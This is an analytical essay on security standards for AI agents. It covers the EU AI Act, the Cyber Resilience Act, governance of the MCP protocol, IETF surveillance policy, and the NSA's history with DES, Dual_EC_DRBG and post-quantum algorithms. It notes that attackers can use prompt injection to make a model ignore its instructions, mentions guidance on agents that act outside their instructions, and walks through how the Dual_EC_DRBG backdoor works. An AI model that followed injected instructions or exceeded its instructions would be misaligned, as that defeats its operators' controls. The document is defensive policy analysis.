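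Article 15 of the AI Act applies only to high-risk systems, and an ordinary coding agent is not one. It could become one if its maker sold a version to an electricity company to repair the software that prevents dangerous overloads, because the Act counts safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk. The 2026 amendments narrowed that category, and an agent meant only to automate work or improve performance does not qualify, even if an electricity company uses it. If the electricity company itself repurposed a general agent for that safety work, the company would take over the provider's legal duties.

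For the high-risk version, Article 15(5) requires measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data, poisoned models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. The list does not name prompt injection. The draft standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), defines prompt injection and distinguishes instructions an attacker types directly from those hidden in material the system reads later, such as the package documentation.

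Under the draft, the provider would first describe what the agent can reach and where it operates. The provider would then identify vulnerabilities and threats, decide which risks matter, and choose measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and contain attacks. Next, it would test the agent, including with attacks designed for that agent, and document the results. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider could use another and justify the choice in its documentation.

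Nannini and colleagues argue that the essential requirement already rules out the common practice of relying on a model's instructions for security. Telling a model not to delete files is not a security control, they write, because an attacker may get the model to ignore the instruction. Instead, the tool connected to the model should not offer deletion. For the coding agent, this means an account that cannot read the cloud passwords and a network rule that blocks unknown addresses. The IETF draft on agent authentication follows the same principle by keeping credentials out of the model's reach, so a company could meet both the requirement and the draft with the same engineering work.

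The draft standard may give developers of agents less detail than they need. Its table of contents gives about one page to threats specific to generative models and about two to poisoned training data, although its general measures also apply to agents. Nannini and colleagues found that the January 2026 working drafts of the AI Act standards did not cover agents that delegate to other agents, memory that builds up across sessions, or agents that discover new tools while running. The last gap matters especially for MCP, because the protocol is meant to let agents find tools. A provider could follow the standards completely and still have no presumption of conformity for the risk from tool discovery.

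The CRA's standards have the opposite problem of being too general. The Commission requested 41, including 26 for particular product types but none for AI agents. An ETSI working group excluded browsers with agent functions from its browser standard because it thought the technology was too new and unstable to standardise. The general CRA standards cover matters such as access control, encryption and updates, but not prompt injection.

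Despite this, a high-risk system that meets the CRA's requirements can count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. Nannini and colleagues describe CRA compliance as a substitute, but the 2026 amending regulation limits the effect to what the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers. If the maker of the coding agent based its declaration only on the general CRA standards, an authority could reasonably object that the maker had not dealt with hidden instructions.

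The manager's mail agent is not high-risk, so Article 15 of the AI Act does not apply. If the agent runs entirely as a web service, the CRA may not apply either. In that case, a harmonised standard under either Act would not change the maker's legal position, though data protection law still requires appropriate security for the personal data in the mailbox.

### Three standards for the same attacks

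Europe's draft for the AI Act is one of three documents from formal standards bodies that address attacks on AI systems.

| Document | Written by | Stage | Legal effect in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18282 | CEN and CENELEC | Draft published for comment in May 2026 | Presumption of conformity with Article 15(5), if the Commission cites the final standard |
| EN 304 223 | ETSI | European Standard since December 2025 | No presumption of conformity |
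| ISO/IEC 27090 | ISO and IEC | Final draft registered in March 2026 | No presumption; guidance without testable requirements |

EN 304 223, ISO/IEC 27090 and prEN 18282 all deal with data poisoning and prompt injection. ETSI (2026) names both attacks in announcing EN 304 223, and ISO/IEC 27090 also covers agents that gain extra privileges through a chain of tools. The drafting committees know of one another's work, since prEN 18282 adapts its definition of a data poisoning attack from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090. But as of April 2026, nobody had published a mapping that showed which requirements in one document satisfy those in another (Nannini et al., 2026).

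A mapping between the standards would spare companies duplicate work. The maker of the coding agent might follow ISO/IEC 27090 for customers in Japan, EN 304 223 for a British customer and prEN 18282 for the AI Act. Without a mapping, it would have to compare the texts itself, and no authority would confirm that the comparison was correct. The May draft of prEN 18282 has a one-page annex on related standards, which leaves little room for a clause-by-clause comparison. Several of Nannini's co-authors work in AI compliance and could benefit from the confusion, though anyone who found a published mapping could easily refute them.

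The 2026 amendments require the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with both the AI Act and the other product laws listed in its first annex. The CRA was not on that list when the EU adopted the Act, so the new requests may leave the overlap between CRA and AI Act standards unchanged, even though it is more likely to affect coding agents than most other products.

The European standard EN 304 223 originated with a government outside the EU. In November 2023 the British and American cybersecurity agencies, the NCSC and CISA, published guidelines for developing AI systems securely. The UK government then wrote a voluntary code of practice with 13 principles, published it in January 2025 and took it to ETSI. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* names both documents as the basis of the standard.

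ETSI first issued its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) as a technical specification in April. Like the British code, it has 13 principles. According to UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI*, ETSI broke these down into 72 trackable principles across five phases, from design to the end of a system's life. The specification became a full European Standard in December, less than a year after the British code. The UK government thus gave its text a far wider audience than a national code would have had, but the text did not gain legal force, because the standard supports no EU directive or regulation.

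### How a foundation's specification can enter the European system

A harmonised standard could give MCP legal weight by citing it as a normative reference, but prEN 18282 has no normative references. A provider can point to MCP's token rules as one of its security measures, but following MCP does not give the provider a presumption of conformity.

A protocol foundation that wants to change this can apply to CEN and CENELEC for a liaison with the relevant committee. Its experts could then receive drafts, attend meetings and propose text, but not vote. For MCP, a liaison would be most useful on the discovery of new tools, where the protocol's maintainers know the risks and the January drafts had a gap. The committee's text could not bind the maintainers.

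Under Regulation 1025/2012, the Commission can also identify a specification from outside the formal standards bodies as suitable for public authorities to cite when they buy technology. It can act on a member state's proposal or on its own initiative, and it consults a platform of governments, industry and standards bodies before deciding. In 2014 it identified several internet specifications, including DNSSEC, which lets a computer check that the answer to an internet address lookup is genuine.

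The regulation requires a non-profit organisation to have developed the specification through an open, consensus-based process that favours no particular party. The specification must also be publicly available on reasonable terms and accepted by the market, and its owner must commit to maintaining it. MCP easily meets the market acceptance condition. The consensus condition is harder to meet because of the Lead Maintainers' veto and the Platinum members' share of the votes, which also made it doubtful that MCP met the American definition.

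Identification would let a city require MCP in a tender for an agent that handles planning applications, but would not oblige it to. Private buyers could ignore the decision. Identification would apply to a particular version of the specification, so the Commission would need to decide how to treat later revisions.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires of open-source foundations

European law can also impose duties on a foundation because of its software. Most agents contain open-source code, and the organisations behind that code could seldom meet the duties of a manufacturer. The CRA therefore created a category with lighter duties, the open-source software steward, for organisations other than the manufacturer that give sustained support to particular open-source software intended for commercial use. BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software* (2026)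 counts hosting code and guiding its development as support, and concludes that the definition covers the Linux Foundation, the Eclipse Foundation and the Apache Foundation.

The *Stewards Playbook* from OpenSSF, the Linux Foundation's security project, starts with a steward's main duty, which is to write a cybersecurity policy that promotes secure development and effective handling of vulnerabilities, and to document it so that others can verify it. A steward must also cooperate with the authorities that supervise the market. If it takes part in developing the software, it must report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and it must report severe incidents on the systems it provides for development. The European Commission confirms that stewards face no administrative fines under the Act. The authorities can still require a steward to correct a failure.

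These duties probably apply to the Agentic AI Foundation, though not for everything it maintains. The foundation is a fund within the Linux Foundation, so the legal steward would be the Linux Foundation or one of its companies. Being a non-profit does not exempt it. Sorena's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a guide to the law, explains that when a non-profit publishes open-source software, this does not count as commercial activity if all its surplus goes to non-profit aims. The non-profit may then be a steward instead of a manufacturer.

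The Eclipse Foundation's *Update to the Stewards white paper*, drawing on the Commission's draft guidance of March 2026, adds that an organisation's status depends on the project and that one organisation can have both roles. The goose agent and MCP's software development kits (SDKs) are programs that companies build into products, so they fit the definition well. AGENTS.md is a file format and the MCP specification is a document, so the duties probably do not apply to either. The Commission adopted its final guidance on 27 July 2026, but Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that it is not legally binding, and a court could interpret the scope differently.

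This division leaves protocol design largely outside the law. If an MCP SDK wrongly accepted a token issued for another server, the steward's policy would have to cover how to handle the fault. But making authorization optional is a design choice the Core Maintainers made in a document, and the steward rules do not require them to change it.

Manufacturers that ship products containing the SDK have much heavier duties. They must check the components they use, report any vulnerability they find in an open-source component to its maintainer, and share any fix they have written. These reports and fixes could benefit MCP more than the steward's policy does. A German manufacturer that finds a flaw while preparing for the CRA must report it to the project, which can then fix it for users everywhere.

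### Who drafts the standards and who can read them

The first objection to the European method is that it lets companies write the public rules meant to restrain them. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of the JTC 21 members it could identify came from companies or consultancies and only about a tenth from civil society. Companies with a direct interest can afford to send more people to more meetings.

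Supporters reply that although companies draft the standards, national standards bodies vote on them and the Commission can refuse to cite them. Companies are direct members of ETSI, but under a 2022 amendment to Regulation 1025/2012, only the national bodies may decide whether to accept a Commission request for a standard and whether to adopt the resulting text.

However, the votes come after the drafting group has settled most of the details. JTC 21 was reviewing more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of its risk management draft, according to Nannini and colleagues. A trade union or small company can submit a request fairly cheaply, but it needs a paid specialist to follow the request through months of meetings. The EU funds organisations to represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment, and they can argue in the committees but not vote. This helps, but a few specialists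 have to cover many committees.

The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) describes the public enquiry as a way for people outside the national standards bodies to take part. Anyone in a country with a CEN or CENELEC member may comment on a draft. People in Germany had two months, until 15 July 2026, to comment on prEN 18282. An American maintainer of MCP had no such right and would have needed a European colleague to submit comments.

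The industry process has no clear advantage here, since a proposal for MCP is free to write but needs a sponsor. Small organisations can give their views in both systems, but large companies have the resources to stay involved until the decision.

Limited access to the text is a stronger objection. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German edition of prEN 18282, costs at least €149.80, although DIN lets registered users read drafts online during an enquiry. It is one of seven main standards for the AI Act, and Nannini and colleagues think a provider who relies on these standards needs all of them. Earlier working drafts are confidential, so in April Nannini and colleagues could not quote specific clauses from most of the standards. MCP's specification is free to read at every stage, so researchers can look for flaws before anyone has to comply.

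The method does not depend on charging high prices for standards. ETSI provides its standards for free, including EN 304 223, and since November 2025 it has also published its drafts for the CRA. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case that two non-profits brought mainly over toy safety standards, that an overriding public interest justified disclosing harmonised standards. The court reasoned that these standards form part of EU law and that people must be able to find out what the law requires of them. The ruling supports access to standards that the Commission has already cited, but it does little for someone who wants to criticise a working draft.

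### WAPI and governments that choose the wrong technology

Critics of legislation also warn that governments will pick a bad technology and force everyone to use it. They usually cite WAPI, China's 2003 wireless security standard.

China's WAPI standard responded to a real weakness in Wi-Fi security. In 2001 researchers had broken WEP, the original protection for Wi-Fi, so a nearby attacker could read supposedly private traffic. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional body that writes the Wi-Fi standards, was still working on a replacement, 802.11i, when China's standards authorities issued WAPI in May 2003. The IEEE completed 802.11i in June 2004. Under WAPI, the device and the access point each present a certificate, and a separate server checks both. The Chinese authorities made WAPI compulsory for wireless equipment sold in China from December 2003,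 with a transition period for some products until June 2004.

WAPI did not work with 802.11i, so manufacturers would have needed separate designs for China. The government also disclosed the encryption algorithm, SMS4, to only a small group of Chinese companies, so outside cryptographers could not examine it for weaknesses. Foreign manufacturers would have had to work with one of these companies, often a competitor, and might have had to show it their designs.

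Intel said it would not meet the deadline, and the US government objected to WAPI as a trade barrier. In April 2004 China agreed to postpone the requirement indefinitely. It published the algorithm in January 2006, but two months later the national bodies in ISO and IEC rejected WAPI and approved 802.11i. But from 2009 Chinese regulators approved mobile phones with Wi-Fi if they supported WAPI too, so manufacturers added it alongside the international standard.

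The SMS4 algorithm turned out to be sound, and it later became part of an ISO/IEC encryption standard under the name SM4. China's mistake was to require one method, keep part of it secret and make it incompatible with the equipment everyone else was building. A law could instead have required wireless equipment to authenticate both ends of a connection and encrypt the traffic with a publicly reviewed algorithm. 802.11i would have met that requirement once it was finished, and WAPI could have met it once China had published SMS4.

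WAPI is therefore a good argument against laws that specify the means, but a weak one against laws that specify the result. Under Article 15(5), the makers of the coding agent could replace every security technique they use without any change to the Act. In practice, a harmonised standard favours the methods it describes, because proving that another method is equally good takes time and legal advice. prEN 18282 limits this effect by citing no outside specification and accepting justified alternatives, so a developer who wants to know exactly what to build gets less help from it than from MCP's token rules.

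The risk would grow if the Commission used its power to adopt common specifications. Its officials could then choose the technical means themselves, under pressure from a missed deadline and without the standards committees' experts. Unlike China's authorities in 2003, they would have to consult an advisory forum and accept equivalent solutions. These safeguards would prevent a poor choice from excluding better technology entirely, but small companies might still use the specified means because they could not afford to prove that an alternative was equivalent.

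## The view that protocol developers should keep governments at a distance

Some internet engineers fear that a government might choose a poor technology on purpose, not just by mistake as WAPI's critics feared. Governments that advise on how to protect communications also have police and intelligence agencies that want to read them. On this view, protocol developers should check a government's security advice as they would check a competitor's, and give it no special weight.

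The view comes from internet engineering, and its main statements are at least ten years older than MCP. It applies fairly easily to agents, because an agent's tool calls reveal what its owner reads and pays for. If an AI application secretly copied its user's tool calls to an investigator, the investigator would learn far more than from a tapped phone. MCP also takes its authorization rules from the IETF, where engineers have argued about government access for thirty years.

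### Three IETF statements

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption and promoted key escrow, in which a government or other third party holds copies of users' private keys. The two groups that oversee the IETF's work, the Internet Architecture Board (IAB) and the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), opposed both policies in RFC 1984 (IAB and IESG, 1996). They argued that if one country can break a system, so can other countries, large companies and some criminals. They also argued that an escrow centre would give attackers a new target. If the centre held the keys people use for signatures, its staff could impersonate them, and defendants could claim that the government had forged the evidence. Serious criminals would encrypt their messages with another system first to evade escrow.

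In 2015, during a new debate about escrow, the IESG made RFC 1984 a Best Current Practice in a *Document Action*, reasoning that its principles had held up well for nearly two decades.

The IETF does not consider wiretapping requirements when it writes standards, a policy the IAB and IESG set out in *IETF Policy on Wiretapping* (RFC 2804, 2000). The question arose when members of an IETF group working on internet telephony asked whether they should build in interception features, as telephone manufacturers had long done, often because the law required it. The leadership opened a mailing list, which nearly 500 people joined, and 29 people spoke at a meeting in Washington. In a show of hands, few people supported the features and many opposed them, but a sizeable part of the audience abstained.

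The policy takes no moral position on wiretapping. Its reasons are that laws differ between countries and that interception makes a protocol more complex, which tends to make it less secure. A system with a hidden tap also cannot guarantee privacy, because the tap must work without the sender's knowledge. The IAB and IESG still wanted anyone who built such a mechanism to publish it so that others could look for flaws.

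The policy kept wiretapping out of the standards, but equipment still supported it. In *New Rules On Internet Wiretapping Challenged*, Baker (2005) pointed a mailing list to an interception design for Cisco's networks, published in October 2004. Fred Baker had co-written the design and had chaired the IETF when it adopted RFC 2804. In a note attached to Cisco's document, the IESG explained that such designs belong to individual vendors.

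Later events supported the warning that people would misuse these tools. In 2004 and 2005 intruders used the interception functions in Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges to listen to about 100 people, including the prime minister. In 2024 American officials found that Chinese hackers had entered the systems that US telephone companies use for court-ordered wiretaps.

*Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (RFC 7258; Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014) recorded the IETF's consensus that protocols should, where they can, make indiscriminate, large-scale surveillance much more expensive or impossible. It followed the 2013 disclosures by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The RFC uses "attack" as a technical term that implies nothing about motive. A protocol can't block a criminal's surveillance while allowing a benevolent agency to use the same technique,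 so it has to resist both.

Farrell and Tschofenig wrote that people developing IETF specifications must be able to explain how they considered pervasive monitoring. This would apply to the IETF draft on agent identity, because the draft requires audit records that an intelligence agency could collect from many companies.

None of the three statements excludes government employees from the IETF. A NIST employee co-edited the BGPsec specification, and an NSA employee is among the reviewers thanked in a disputed draft on new encryption. Keeping governments at a distance therefore means refusing their requirements for access and checking their advice independently.

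### DES and AES

The case for suspicion rests largely on the record of the NSA, which both breaks foreign codes and protects American secrets. US law requires NIST to consult the NSA on cryptography.

In the 1970s NIST's predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, asked for a cipher to protect unclassified government data. IBM submitted one, the NSA assessed it, and in 1977 it became the Data Encryption Standard (DES). According to an NSA history declassified decades later, the agency helped IBM strengthen the cipher's substitution tables, which replace small groups of bits with others. The NSA also pressed IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56.

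The tables were public but the reasons for them were secret, so many cryptographers suspected a hidden weakness. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and tracks how the difference spreads. It worked well against several ciphers, but DES was unusually resistant. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the designers at IBM, revealed that the team had known about the attack in 1974 and kept it secret after discussions with the NSA.

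The weakness in DES was its 56-bit key. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, so trying every 64-bit key would take 256 times as much work. In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could find a DES key in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found one in 56 hours. The NSA had strengthened DES against more sophisticated attacks but kept it weak against anyone who could afford such a machine, which at first meant mostly governments.

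NIST chose the replacement through an open contest. In 1997 it published its requirements and criteria for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), including keys of at least 128 bits. It accepted 15 candidates, and for two years cryptographers, including the competitors, tried to break them and published the results. In October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and explained the choice in a long report. The NSA measured how fast the finalists would run in hardware, and in 2003 it approved AES for classified information.

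### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption software needs random numbers for its keys. A random number generator keeps a secret number, called its state, and uses it to produce output that should be impossible to predict. Dual_EC_DRBG, which NIST published in 2006 as one of four approved generators, uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Points on such a curve can be added, and multiplying a point by a number means adding it to itself that many times. The multiplication is quick, but recovering the number from the result should be infeasible.

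The generator works as follows.

1. It multiplies P by its current state. The x-coordinate of the result becomes the new state, s.
2. It multiplies Q by s and outputs the x-coordinate of sQ, leaving out the first 16 bits.
3. To produce more output it starts again from step 1, so the next state is the x-coordinate of sP.

Suppose whoever chose the points first picked a secret number d and set P = dQ. This person can take one block of output and try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits to recover sQ. Multiplying sQ by d gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, and the x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next state. A little more output shows which guess was right. Only someone who knows d can use this method to predict everything the generator will produce, including encryption keys.

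*How far did the NSA go to weaken cryptography standards*, an article from September 2013, notes that people knew from the start that the NSA had co-written the generator. But NIST never explained how P and Q were chosen. Emails it released in 2014 show that one of its cryptographers asked about Q in 2004. A colleague on the drafting committee replied that the NSA had rejected generating Q in a way others could check, and that he was not allowed to discuss this publicly.

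In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed at a conference that a number like d could exist. They did not accuse the NSA, and they could not show that anyone knew d. NIST kept the generator. Users could create their own points, but a product had to use the published ones to pass government validation.

In September 2013, newspapers reported, based on Edward Snowden's documents, that the NSA had worked to weaken commercial encryption and had written a standard that NIST adopted in 2006. Within days, NIST advised against using Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator in that standard. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in a widely used toolkit. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its products. NIST removed the generator from its draft guideline in April 2014 and from the final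 version in 2015.

No public document proves that the NSA knew d, although the circumstantial evidence is strong. The design also put users at risk from others. Juniper Networks' firewalls used the same generator with a different Q, and in 2015 the company found unauthorised code in them. Researchers worked out that somebody had replaced Juniper's Q in 2012 and could then have decrypted customers' traffic. The IAB and IESG had warned of a similar risk in 1996.

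### How NIST changed

In 2014 NIST asked a panel of outside experts, including the cryptographer Ron Rivest and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, to review how it writes cryptographic standards. The panel found that NIST had relied too heavily on the NSA. It recommended that NIST make the process more open and hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice for itself and reject it when necessary.

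In 2016 NIST adopted a written process based on principles such as transparency, openness and technical merit. The process calls for periodic reviews of published standards. NIST (2026) is revising its guidelines on Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts web connections. It asked for public comments in May and published them along with its plans. But NIST is still legally required to consult the NSA.

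Trust in the NSA recovered less well. The agency proposed two ciphers, Simon and Speck, to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and experts from several countries objected. According to Techdirt's *NSA-Developed Crypto Technology No Longer Trusted For Use In Global Standards*, even a British delegate who supported the ciphers acknowledged that Dual_EC_DRBG had damaged trust in American government participants. In 2018 ISO left both ciphers out of its standard for lightweight encryption.

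NIST has kept its influence. Kostyuk and Landau (2022) try to explain why it remains "a successful international supplier of strong cryptographic solutions" after Dual_EC_DRBG. Federal agencies must use its cryptographic standards, and NIST notes that other governments and international bodies often adopt them too.

### The post-quantum contest

In December 2016 NIST opened another contest, for algorithms that could withstand attacks by a quantum computer. Regenscheid (2026) explains in NIST's slides that such a computer would threaten the widely used methods for signatures and for agreeing on keys, but would affect ciphers such as AES much less. NIST accepted 69 candidates for the first round. Outside researchers eliminated some that had reached the later rounds. In 2022 one researcher broke Rainbow, a finalist, in a weekend on a laptop, and two others broke SIKE, which had reached the fourth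 round, in about an hour.

NIST published its first three standards in August 2024, including ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on a key. It has also published status reports explaining its choices, most recently in May 2026. The NSA has been more open than it was about DES. It states that it chose the algorithms for systems handling national security information from those NIST had selected (NSA, 2024). In *Updates to the CNSA 2.0 FAQ*, Stern (2025) used NIST's public mailing list to announce changes to the NSA's guidance.

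Engineers disagree about how much this proves. In the discussion *NSA up to their old tricks*, Salz (2025) wrote that Dual_EC_DRBG became a standard because NIST had to follow the NSA's recommendations, while the post-quantum algorithms came from an open global competition. Farrell (2025) replied with amazement that so many academic cryptographers had accepted a contest run by NIST so soon after the scandal. Salz has the stronger argument about the algorithms, since a contest gives outsiders the chance to reject a bad design. But cryptographers can only reject a design for weaknesses they know about, and the NSA knew about differential cryptanalysis long before academics published it.

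### The dispute over hybrids

Since 2025 the IETF has argued about whether TLS should offer ML-KEM alone or only in a hybrid with an older algorithm. In a hybrid, the client and server use both algorithms to agree on a key, so an attacker has to break both to read the traffic. According to Entrust's *NSA Announces Update to Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0* (2024), the NSA has confidence in the new algorithms and will not require hybrids in national security systems.

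Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer who designed the older algorithm in the most common hybrid, sees this as a repeat of Dual_EC_DRBG. Slashdot's *Cryptologist DJB Criticizes Push to Finalize Non-Hybrid Security for Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2025) quotes a post in which he accuses the NSA of using stronger cryptography for its own data while spending money to promote weaker cryptography for everyone else. His series on the subject reached its ninth post with cr.yp.to's *NSA and IETF, part 9* (2026).

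Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, replied in *NSA and IETF, Part 2* (2025) that the theory makes no sense because the NSA requires the same algorithm for its own top-secret information. He also argued that ML-KEM has no room for a backdoor that only the NSA could use. This second argument is strong because Dual_EC_DRBG had fixed constants that could conceal a secret, whereas ML-KEM derives the corresponding numbers from a new random seed for each key.

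Valsorda's reply leaves open the possibility that the NSA has found a mathematical attack that others haven't. Leaving its own secrets exposed to such an attack would be risky for the NSA, but less so if it also protects them in other ways. Its programme for using commercial products with classified data requires two independent layers of encryption.

Dropping the older algorithm has modest benefits. The middle version of ML-KEM sends 1,184 bytes in one direction and 1,088 in the other (Connolly, 2026, *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3*), and the usual hybrid adds 32 bytes each way, or less than 3%. Running one algorithm is also simpler than running two, and some buyers' rules call for ML-KEM alone.

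*Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (Ivezic, 2026) describes how the IETF handled the dispute. The working group's chairs found no consensus to publish the draft in December 2025. After two more rounds, they declared rough consensus in July 2026, estimating support at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and people with relevant expertise. When a European Commission official asked how they had reached this figure, they declined to release any further analysis. Marin Ivezic, who runs a quantum security consulting firm, thinks the decision was defensible but the counting was poor.

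The IETF gave the hybrids more backing than the method in Connolly's draft. *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3* (Kwiatkowski and Stebila, 2026), which defines the hybrids, is on the standards track. Connolly's draft, which was awaiting final editing in November, is only informational. Its entries in the official registry are marked "N" under "Recommended", which means the IETF has not said whether the method is suitable. An inattentive buyer may still mistake publication for approval.

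Connolly's draft also warns of a danger familiar from Dual_EC_DRBG. In ML-KEM, one side learns exactly which random numbers the other side used, so a bad random number generator could reveal its later output. Connolly added the warning after a participant in the debate raised the problem.

### The lattice results and NIST's statement

ML-KEM's security depends on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Its lattices have extra algebraic structure, which makes the algorithm faster but might also help an attacker. The algorithm's official security analysis included the reassurance that the best known attacks did not use this structure. In June, cr.yp.to (2026) criticised that reassurance.

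On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum attack that does use it. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, explains why the attack does not break ML-KEM. For a fixed number of components, the attack's running time grows roughly as n to the power of log n, where n is the size of each component. This is much slower than cryptographers had expected, and it matters for very large n. But ML-KEM keeps n at 256 and adds components to gain strength. Even against the weakest version, the attack would need far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations, vastly more than older attacks need.

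CIRG expects the attack to improve. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum algorithms, encourages hybrids whose components are based on different mathematics, and asks NIST to standardise a wider range of designs. The IETF objectors' concern about lattice structure was therefore reasonable, whether or not they were right about the NSA.

On 3 December NIST (2026) stated that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and it urged organisations to move to them faster. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the statement names no algorithms and gives no technical details. CIRG had already published a technical explanation for the lattice results, so readers did not have to rely on NIST's assessment of them.

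They had less information about a separate set of discoveries. On 2 December the NSA and other agencies announced that AI companies had privately told the government about weaknesses in some cryptography already in use. The agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat. According to Soghoian, Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that the weakness might be in common 256-bit elliptic curves, and the security writer Bruce Schneier had heard something similar. Neither report is confirmed. The older half of the usual hybrid is also an elliptic curve of about that size, so if the reports are right, the hybrid may offer less protection than its supporters assumed. A hybrid of two unrelated post-quantum algorithms would avoid that problem.

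The episode also shows a drawback of keeping governments at a distance. Cloudflare's chief executive said the company had received a briefing, and advised people to assume the older methods were affected. Protocol developers without government contacts had to infer the problem from public hints.

### What separated the good standards from the bad

The NSA took part in all four cases, so its involvement alone does not explain why some went well and others badly.

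| Standard | Public criteria | Published reasons | Outside analysis | Freedom to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | Yes, in outline | None for the tables | Mostly after adoption | Yes, outside federal agencies |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | None for the constants | None for the constants | Found the danger in 2007, but NIST kept the standard | Yes in principle, but validated products had to use the published constants |
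| AES | Yes | Yes | Before adoption | Yes, outside federal agencies |
| Post-quantum | Yes | Yes, though critics dispute some | Before adoption, and continuing | Yes, outside federal agencies and their suppliers |

Publishing the reasons for design choices made the clearest difference. The tables in DES turned out to be sound and the constants in Dual_EC_DRBG were probably a backdoor, but for years outsiders had no good way to tell. Designers now often derive constants by a public formula from a source such as the digits of pi, so that anyone can check that they contain no secret.

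Outside analysis helped most when it came before adoption. Shumow and Ferguson found the problem with Dual_EC_DRBG within about a year of publication, but NIST did not have to answer them. In the two contests, a design had to withstand such criticism to win.

The freedom to refuse a standard mattered less than this view suggests, because people can refuse a standard only if they know it is there and why they might object. Private companies could decline all four standards, but customers of RSA's toolkit got Dual_EC_DRBG by default, and many probably never knew they were using it.

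These features also matter in bodies that governments do not control. NIST published reports explaining its choice of post-quantum algorithms, while the IETF chairs would not explain how they had weighed support for ML-KEM. A protocol foundation could exclude every government and still never publish the reasons for its decisions.

### Does NIST's work on agents have these features?

NIST's work on agents has been mostly open and voluntary so far. Its request for information and its concept paper were public, and it has summarised the responses to both. Most of the standards it is considering, including MCP and OAuth, are free for anyone to read and attack. Most companies are also free to ignore its advice. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is voluntary guidance from October on AI agents that act outside their instructions during training or testing.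 It openly names the NSA as an author.

NIST's selection criteria and reasons will matter more if it chooses between competing identity designs. In the AES contest, NIST told entrants in advance how it would judge them, but it does not have to do this when it requests comments. It also does not have to explain how it used the comments, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether the NSA's advice prevailed on its merits.

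A backdoor like the one in Dual_EC_DRBG would be hard to hide in advice such as "use short-lived tokens", which contains no unexplained constants. The conflict of interest is more likely to affect what the government withholds. An intelligence agency that knew of a reliable prompt injection could use it to read a foreign official's mailbox through the official's AI agent, and would lose that access if it told the model's developer. NIST's centre for AI standards tests models for such attacks, so developers need to know whether it always passes on what it finds.

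### What would settle the dispute

Historical records could settle part of this dispute. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses that AI companies have now reported, and notes that only people with access to classified information can answer. The case for distance would be much stronger if the agency knew and kept quiet while the government approved the affected methods. Evidence that it did not know would clear it in this instance, but would be little guide to its conduct in others. Bernstein sued the US government in 2022 for records of the NSA's part in the post-quantum contest. Those records could show whether NIST ever rejected the agency's advice.

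NIST could start collecting better evidence about agents now. It could publish each technical change that the NSA proposes to NIST's guidance, with the reasons and NIST's response. Researchers could later check whether the changes had made agents safer. The centre could also report how many weaknesses it finds in agents, how quickly it tells developers and how many it withholds. The government already has a process for deciding whether to disclose security flaws, but Soghoian thinks it is biased towards secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics of encryption.

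Even with complete records, developers would still have to make a judgement about risk. The NSA knew enough in the 1970s to protect DES against an attack that academics took more than a decade to publish. A developer who ignores the agency entirely gives up that kind of help, but one who accepts its advice without reasons could end up with another Dual_EC_DRBG. Insisting on reasons that outsiders can check avoids most of that danger, but developers would then have to turn down some good advice, because the NSA could not have explained the tables in DES without revealing the attack.

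## Whether formal standards can keep pace with protocol releases

Government security advice is of little use if it describes a protocol developers no longer use. The NSA (2026) released guidance on MCP's security on 20 May. The next day, MCP's maintainers locked the text of a revision that removed sessions, a feature the guidance covered. They published the revision that July.

### Two calendars side by side

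Each version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is named after the date of its last incompatible change, and MCP's *Protocol Versions* lists five versions. The calendar below shows these alongside the US government's work on agents and the European standards for the AI Act. The European Commission first requested those standards in May 2023.

| Date | MCP | Governments and formal standards bodies |
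|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | | Commission requests AI Act standards, due April 2025 |
| 5 November 2024 | First version | |
| 26 March 2025 | Adds authorization based on OAuth | |
| 18 June 2025 | Moves the issuing of tokens to separate servers | |
| 27 August 2025 | | Planned start of public enquiry on prEN 18282, the AI cybersecurity standard |
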